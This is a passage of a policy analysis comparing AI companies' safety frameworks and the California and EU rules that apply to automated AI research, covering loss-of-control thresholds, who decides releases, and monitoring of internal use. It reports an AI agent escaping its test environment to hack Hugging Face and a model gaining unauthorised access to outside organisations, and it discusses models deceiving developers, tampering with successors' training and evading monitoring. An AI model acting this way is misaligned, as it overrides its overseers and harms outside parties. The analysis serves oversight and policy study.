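The frameworks are most detailed about protecting weights. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 74% for its security measures, the highest score in that category. No company scored above 40% on safeguards against misuse. The median score on measures against loss of control was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%.

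Security measures and misuse filters don't restrain a company's own engineers. A safeguard for automated research would have to limit what the models do inside the company or ensure that people can follow their work. For example, a company could require a person to approve every change a model makes to training code, cap the computing power agents may use without permission, or slow training when its tests fall behind. None of the five companies commits to any of these measures.

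Meta comes closest. Its near-term plans for loss of control are to detect more of the relevant behaviour, keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, write safety cases before its models show the relevant abilities, and track how automated research affects the pace of progress. A company needs to know that its research has sped up before it can decide to slow it, though tracking alone doesn't slow anything down. Writing safety cases early also fits the advice in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. The paper came out of a two-day workshop, where twenty participants agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations for developers to follow before reaching them. Most frameworks tell the company to look for safeguards after it reaches a threshold.

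Meta's threshold also makes it easier to say what an adequate safeguard would be. Meta rates whether a model would contribute to a particular failure, in which the company develops models faster than it can evaluate them. It could therefore reduce the risk without weakening the model, by testing faster or developing more slowly. Microsoft instead rates what a model can do, which safeguards do little to change.

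### Who makes the decision

When a model crosses the threshold at Amazon, the evaluators report it to the senior vice-president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes the final decision on release. The senior vice-president runs the team that built the model and would gain the most from using it.

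Meta concentrates the decision further, in its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. They set a model's risk level, and either of them can ask for more tests or approve deployment. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who is presumably also responsible for how well Meta's models perform. A board at Meta oversees the process, and the company is developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

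Microsoft gives the decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. They receive a written case that the model's risk is low or medium, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. Microsoft at least identifies these executives by their governance role, not by a role in building models. It also subjects the framework to internal audit, for which Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score, though only 50%.

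xAI names nobody. It assigns "risk owners" to watch for incidents, but it doesn't identify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues gave its 2025 framework 10% for its decision procedure, equal lowest with Cohere, and found little in Magic's policy about how the company governs it. Some smaller signatories do better. G42 has a board of four for these decisions, made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, its head of responsible AI, its head of technology risk and its chief lawyer. At Naver the company's board or its risk committee makes the final decision.

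Independent oversight matters more for research automation than for weapons, because a company that switches off its automated research team could lose its place in the industry, and the people who run AI development would be the first affected. At OpenAI, a safety group makes recommendations and the leadership can accept the remaining risk, but the board can reverse the decision. None of the five companies in the comparison describes a check as strong as this board power.

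### One unreleased model under every framework

The example is again the company with the January model, now in more detail. Copies of the model choose the experiments, write the code, run the training and interpret the results, at a tenth of what the staff cost. The staff read summaries. No outsider has access, and the weights are well guarded. The company cannot show that any of its safeguards is adequate, and it is already training the successor. The table covers the case where the company's tests have detected all this.

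| Framework | Does it cross a threshold? | What the company has to do | Compared with the Seoul promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, on the broad reading | Secure the weights and hold back the release; internal use can continue | Covers "deploy" only |
| Microsoft | Yes, Critical | Pause development and deployment | Covers both |
| Magic | Yes | Adopt safety measures, with a pause "in the worst case" | Covers "develop", at Magic's discretion |
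| xAI | No published threshold | Stop if it finds the risk unacceptable | Covers both, but outsiders can't check |
| Meta | Yes, high or critical | Stop internal use until safeguards work; continue the successor only if risk is acceptable | Covers both |
| OpenAI | Yes, Critical | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards | Covers both, but leadership can accept remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, automation | Judge whether the risk is acceptable | No stated duty to stop |
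| Anthropic | Yes | Unilateral pause commitments dropped in February 2026 | Weaker than in 2025 |
| G42, Cohere | No | Nothing | Not triggered |
| Naver, NVIDIA | No | Nothing specific | Not triggered |

Amazon's result is the most troubling because the company could follow its framework fully and still break its Seoul promise, by continuing development after crossing its own threshold without adequate safeguards. Amazon's reason for the threshold is that automated research could speed up the development of dangerous models. That happens before release, which weakens any argument that a model nobody outside the company can use poses no risk to the public.

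Microsoft's framework gives the firmest result, but only if its executives admit they have no adequate safeguard. They could instead argue that monitoring and restricted access had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and the framework gives outsiders no way to contradict them. The two upper levels of Meta's framework fit the two models surprisingly well. The finished model could be rated high because its internal deployment contributes to the failure that Meta worries about, and the successor could be rated critical because its continued development does. It is uncertain whether Meta would read its rules this way, because it decides between the two levels only after further threat modelling and safety cases.

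xAI decides the outcome entirely by its own private judgement. Its clause would let it stop everything, including internal use, or carry on if it found the risk acceptable. Google DeepMind's position is similar, though it gives examples of when it would accept the risk, such as when safeguards reduce the danger to an appropriate level or when its security matches that of its competitors' models. The January company has security that matches its competitors' but lacks safeguards that reduce the danger to an appropriate level.

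Of the companies without a threshold, Naver would probably notice the change first, because it aims to evaluate its systems for loss of control every three months, and earlier if their performance has grown sixfold. But it has no rule for how to respond to what it finds. G42 would test for biology and hacking capabilities and might stop for one of those reasons. Cohere would check that the new model was not significantly worse than the old one.

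None of these four would break the Seoul promise, because a company commits to stop only when it cannot keep risk below the thresholds it has set. Amazon, which set a threshold for this risk, would break the promise, while Cohere, which rejected the idea of one, would not. The eight signatories that METR counts as having no framework also have no published threshold to cross, but they have already missed the deadline for setting one.

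Amazon could fix most of its problem by changing a few words. It now promises not to release a model above the threshold without adequate safeguards. If it promised not to *use* such a model without them, the rule would apply in January instead of July.

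## What California and the European Union require

The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, but since 2026 two laws have backed parts of the frameworks that companies wrote to meet them with penalties. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a recognised way to do so. California's law covers more of a company's internal use of its models, but only the European code mentions research automation.

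### California makes a company's own words enforceable

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most of its duties on a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up like Magic is probably too small to qualify.

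A large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and its protection of unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. California doesn't set the thresholds, but a company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

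A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and negligible for Amazon or Microsoft. A lawsuit over a broken safety promise would probably hurt these companies more.

How much a court could enforce depends on what the company wrote, so a company that promises less takes on less legal risk. Microsoft promises to "pause development and deployment" when it cannot reduce a risk, and a judge could find out whether it paused. xAI promises to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, so a judge would have to ask whether xAI had really made that finding.

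Meta's change log gives no reason for dropping the "Stop" label, and xAI gave none for removing its limit on lying. If those changes were material and the companies didn't explain them elsewhere, they didn't meet the 30-day rule on justifying changes.

### Why faster research is not a "catastrophic risk"

Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must do one of the following:

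- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Research automation is not on the list, so a laboratory that doubles its pace this way has not had an incident. Evading control doesn't cover it either, since a model that trains its successor as its engineers instruct has not evaded their control. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators folded an earlier version's separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk.

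A lawyer could still argue that the definition covers acceleration, because it refers to a company's use of "a frontier model" and an incident involving "a frontier model", and these need not be the same model. In the previous section's example, the company has an unreleased model in January that can do all its research. By June that model has built a successor, which helps someone make a pathogen that kills sixty people. The company's use of the January model arguably contributed to those deaths. The company could answer that it tests every model for weapons knowledge and had no reason to foresee the disaster. This is the enabling-capability argument again, and if it succeeds, SB 53 requires no threshold for the January model's research ability.

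SB 53 still handles internal use better than most company frameworks. A large developer must explain how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

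The January company would therefore normally have to send the state a summary by April, three months before its planned release. But the summary has to cover only risks that fit the definition. The company could truthfully report a low risk of weapons, crimes and evasion without mentioning that its research now runs at five times the old pace. The public would not see the summary, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law. The company does not have to publish a report on the model until it "deploys" the model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party.

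If the January model secretly tampered with its successor's training, the company would probably have to report it within 15 days. SB 53 counts it as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may not cover a research engineer who notices that nobody reads the model's code any more, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel, which Meta was still developing in April 2026.

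Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Europe names research automation but asks for no threshold

The European Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk at a tenth of California's computing threshold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories of the code must always assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that follows the chapter must therefore assess loss of control, which Cohere and G42 leave out of their published frameworks.

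The text, which is available in English in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mentions research automation in two places. The definition of loss of control includes self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models as possible origins of the risk. An appendix lists fourteen model capabilities that signatories should treat as potential sources of systemic risk, including the capability "to automate AI research and development". The same list includes the ability to handle images and to use tools, so a signatory has to consider research automation but doesn't have to set a threshold for it.

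The code's rule on thresholds is stricter than anything in SB 53. For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must also describe the safeguards required at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

A company could meet this rule without covering research automation. For example, its next tier for loss of control might be a model that can disable a standard monitoring system in half of all test runs when told to. That tier is measurable, and the company's models may not have reached it. But they could do all of the company's research without reaching it. The company would still have to justify how its tiers keep the overall risk acceptable, so European officials could ask why it had left out research automation.

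Several other rules suit automated research surprisingly well:

- A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or *using* a model only if the risks are acceptable, and "use" includes its own use.
- It must reassess its framework if it has reason to believe the framework no longer works, and one example is a material change in how it develops models.
- Its report on each model must describe how people have used the model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The report must also outline how the company will develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.
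- Its security must protect against insiders, and the code counts AI models as possible insiders. Amazon has signed the code, so it would have to extend its employee security rules to AI agents for any model the chapter covers.

The code is weaker on timing, because it calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life but the full assessment and the report are due only when the company places the model on the market. The January company would therefore report to Brussels in July, or not at all if it never released the model.

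| | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Research automation | Not named | Named as a source of risk |
| Thresholds | Whatever the company chooses | Measurable tiers for each of four risks |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Allowed only if risk is acceptable; described in the report at release |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
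| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Who signed the European code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. Eight of them also made the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The other eleven Seoul signatories, including Meta, NVIDIA, G42, Naver and the three Chinese companies, are not on the list.

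Mistral, one of the eight, has not published the framework it promised at Seoul, but the code would require it to write one for any model with systemic risk. Cohere, another of the eight, has called thresholds for autonomous research speculative, yet it signed the code, which lists automated research as a source of risk. The chapter applies to a company only once it has a model with systemic risk, so neither has necessarily broken its commitments under the code.

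xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter on 31 July 2025. Companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI therefore has to show that it complies with the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules by other means.

Meta had refused to sign the code two weeks earlier. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta is still bound by the Act, so if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it must assess and reduce the risks and persuade the AI Office that its own method is good enough.

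Kaplan's complaint about scope has some merit for research automation. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, while the code's rule on acceptable risk also covers a signatory's own use of its models. A company that never releases its best model could argue that the Act doesn't apply to that model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100. They assumed that the chapter would cover only 5 to 15 companies,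 and warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw "or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

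The first real dispute over the Act is about how far it applies inside a laboratory, which is the question that matters most for research automation. Over the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews, the AI Office found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing.

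If the lawyers are right that the exemption covers a test that damaged outsiders, it would protect a company even better when its models do research and harm nobody. If the Commission wins, it will have a precedent for questioning what companies do with unreleased models, though an escaped agent is an easier case than a company using its models to speed up research.

By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. On 16 November, the AI Office also briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on technological developments, including the automation of AI research. So officials are following the automation of AI research, but their known questions to companies concern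 incidents and monitoring, not the pace of research.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which several nonprofits urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The nonprofits point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask for the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. To find out whether research had accelerated, an official would need the same kind of records that METR used at Anthropic.

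### How OpenAI translated its categories

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI wrote a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (Microsoft's framework has the same title), to meet the baseline requirements of the new laws. This document serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for the EU.

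OpenAI's legal document uses the code's four risks and places self-improvement under loss of control. Its definition of loss of control combines the European wording, about people being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down a model", with the Californian list of crimes. The domain has three tiers. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but isn't close to expert humans. A Tier 2 model is broadly equal to an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its reasoning. A Tier 3 model surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out evasion.

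This translation leaves out speed. The Preparedness Framework treats a sustained fivefold pace as a sign of Critical, but none of the legal tiers mentions pace. The legal tiers also combine ability with stealth. A model that did an expert engineer's work all day and never hid anything would be too capable for Tier 1. If Tier 2 requires both traits, the model wouldn't qualify for it either, though it would probably be High under the Preparedness Framework.

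The legal framework is also narrow in scope. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal models where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight, which is close to what SB 53 requires. It would not cover an unreleased model that openly did all of OpenAI's research.

OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond current law. Separating these practices from its legal document makes sense for the company's lawyers, but it puts the stricter thresholds in the document that is harder to enforce. California's Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework also meets SB 53's broad definition of a framework, since it documents how OpenAI manages severe risks. OpenAI's statement that a different document is its legal one would make that argument harder.

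### Did the law cause the 2026 additions?

Meta, Microsoft and xAI added or rewrote sections on loss of control between December 2025 and June 2026, as the laws took effect. The table separates what each company states from inferences based on the wording and dates.

| Change | What the company states | What the wording and timing suggest |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025: review of oversight evasion before extensive internal use | It reissued the framework to comply with California's law | The new line closely tracks two clauses of SB 53 |
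| Microsoft, February 2026: loss of control and harmful manipulation | The update follows the new laws and the EU code | These were the two of the code's four risks that it lacked |
| Meta, April 2026: loss of control | Its threat modelling found that many routes to losing control share a few failures | SB 53 had been in force for three months; the definition resembles the code's |
| xAI, June 2026: four risk domains | No reason for dropping its old limit | The domains match the code's, a month before EU enforcement began |

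Microsoft is the clearest case of legal influence, because the company's own explanation matches the text. The evidence for xAI is nearly as strong, since its rule on when to proceed also comes from the code. But xAI's drafts had covered loss of control since February 2025, before the code existed, so the law explains why the domain changed form but not why xAI included it.

Meta's motives are harder to establish. Its promise to report to the authorities on internal use is very close to what SB 53 requires. But Meta did not add harmful manipulation, which a company copying the European list would have added. In its account of threat modelling, Meta explains how it designed the new domain but not why it added one in April 2026. Its models were also getting better at research, which would have been a good reason to add the domain even without any law.

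The law explains the companies' headings much better than it explains what they wrote under them. Microsoft has no risk levels for loss of control, and xAI's published text names no measurable limit, though both signed a chapter of the code that requires measurable tiers for it. They may have given the AI Office fuller versions, since the code allows a company to publish only a summary. Meta, which refused to sign, wrote the most detailed treatment of research automation of the three, with a checkpoint, a threshold and a rule for detecting acceleration. Neither regime specifically requires any of these. Meta may have needed to write more because, not having signed the code, it has to prove that its own method works.

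Amazon signed the whole code, but the public framework it was using in January 2026 still left out loss of control. It may have added the subject since then, or included it in a version that only the AI Office has seen.

The laws may also have weakened some commitments. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, Meta replaced "Stop", and xAI removed its only number for loss of control. All three changes came after California made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. None of the companies has given legal exposure as its reason, and competition would have pushed them in the same direction.
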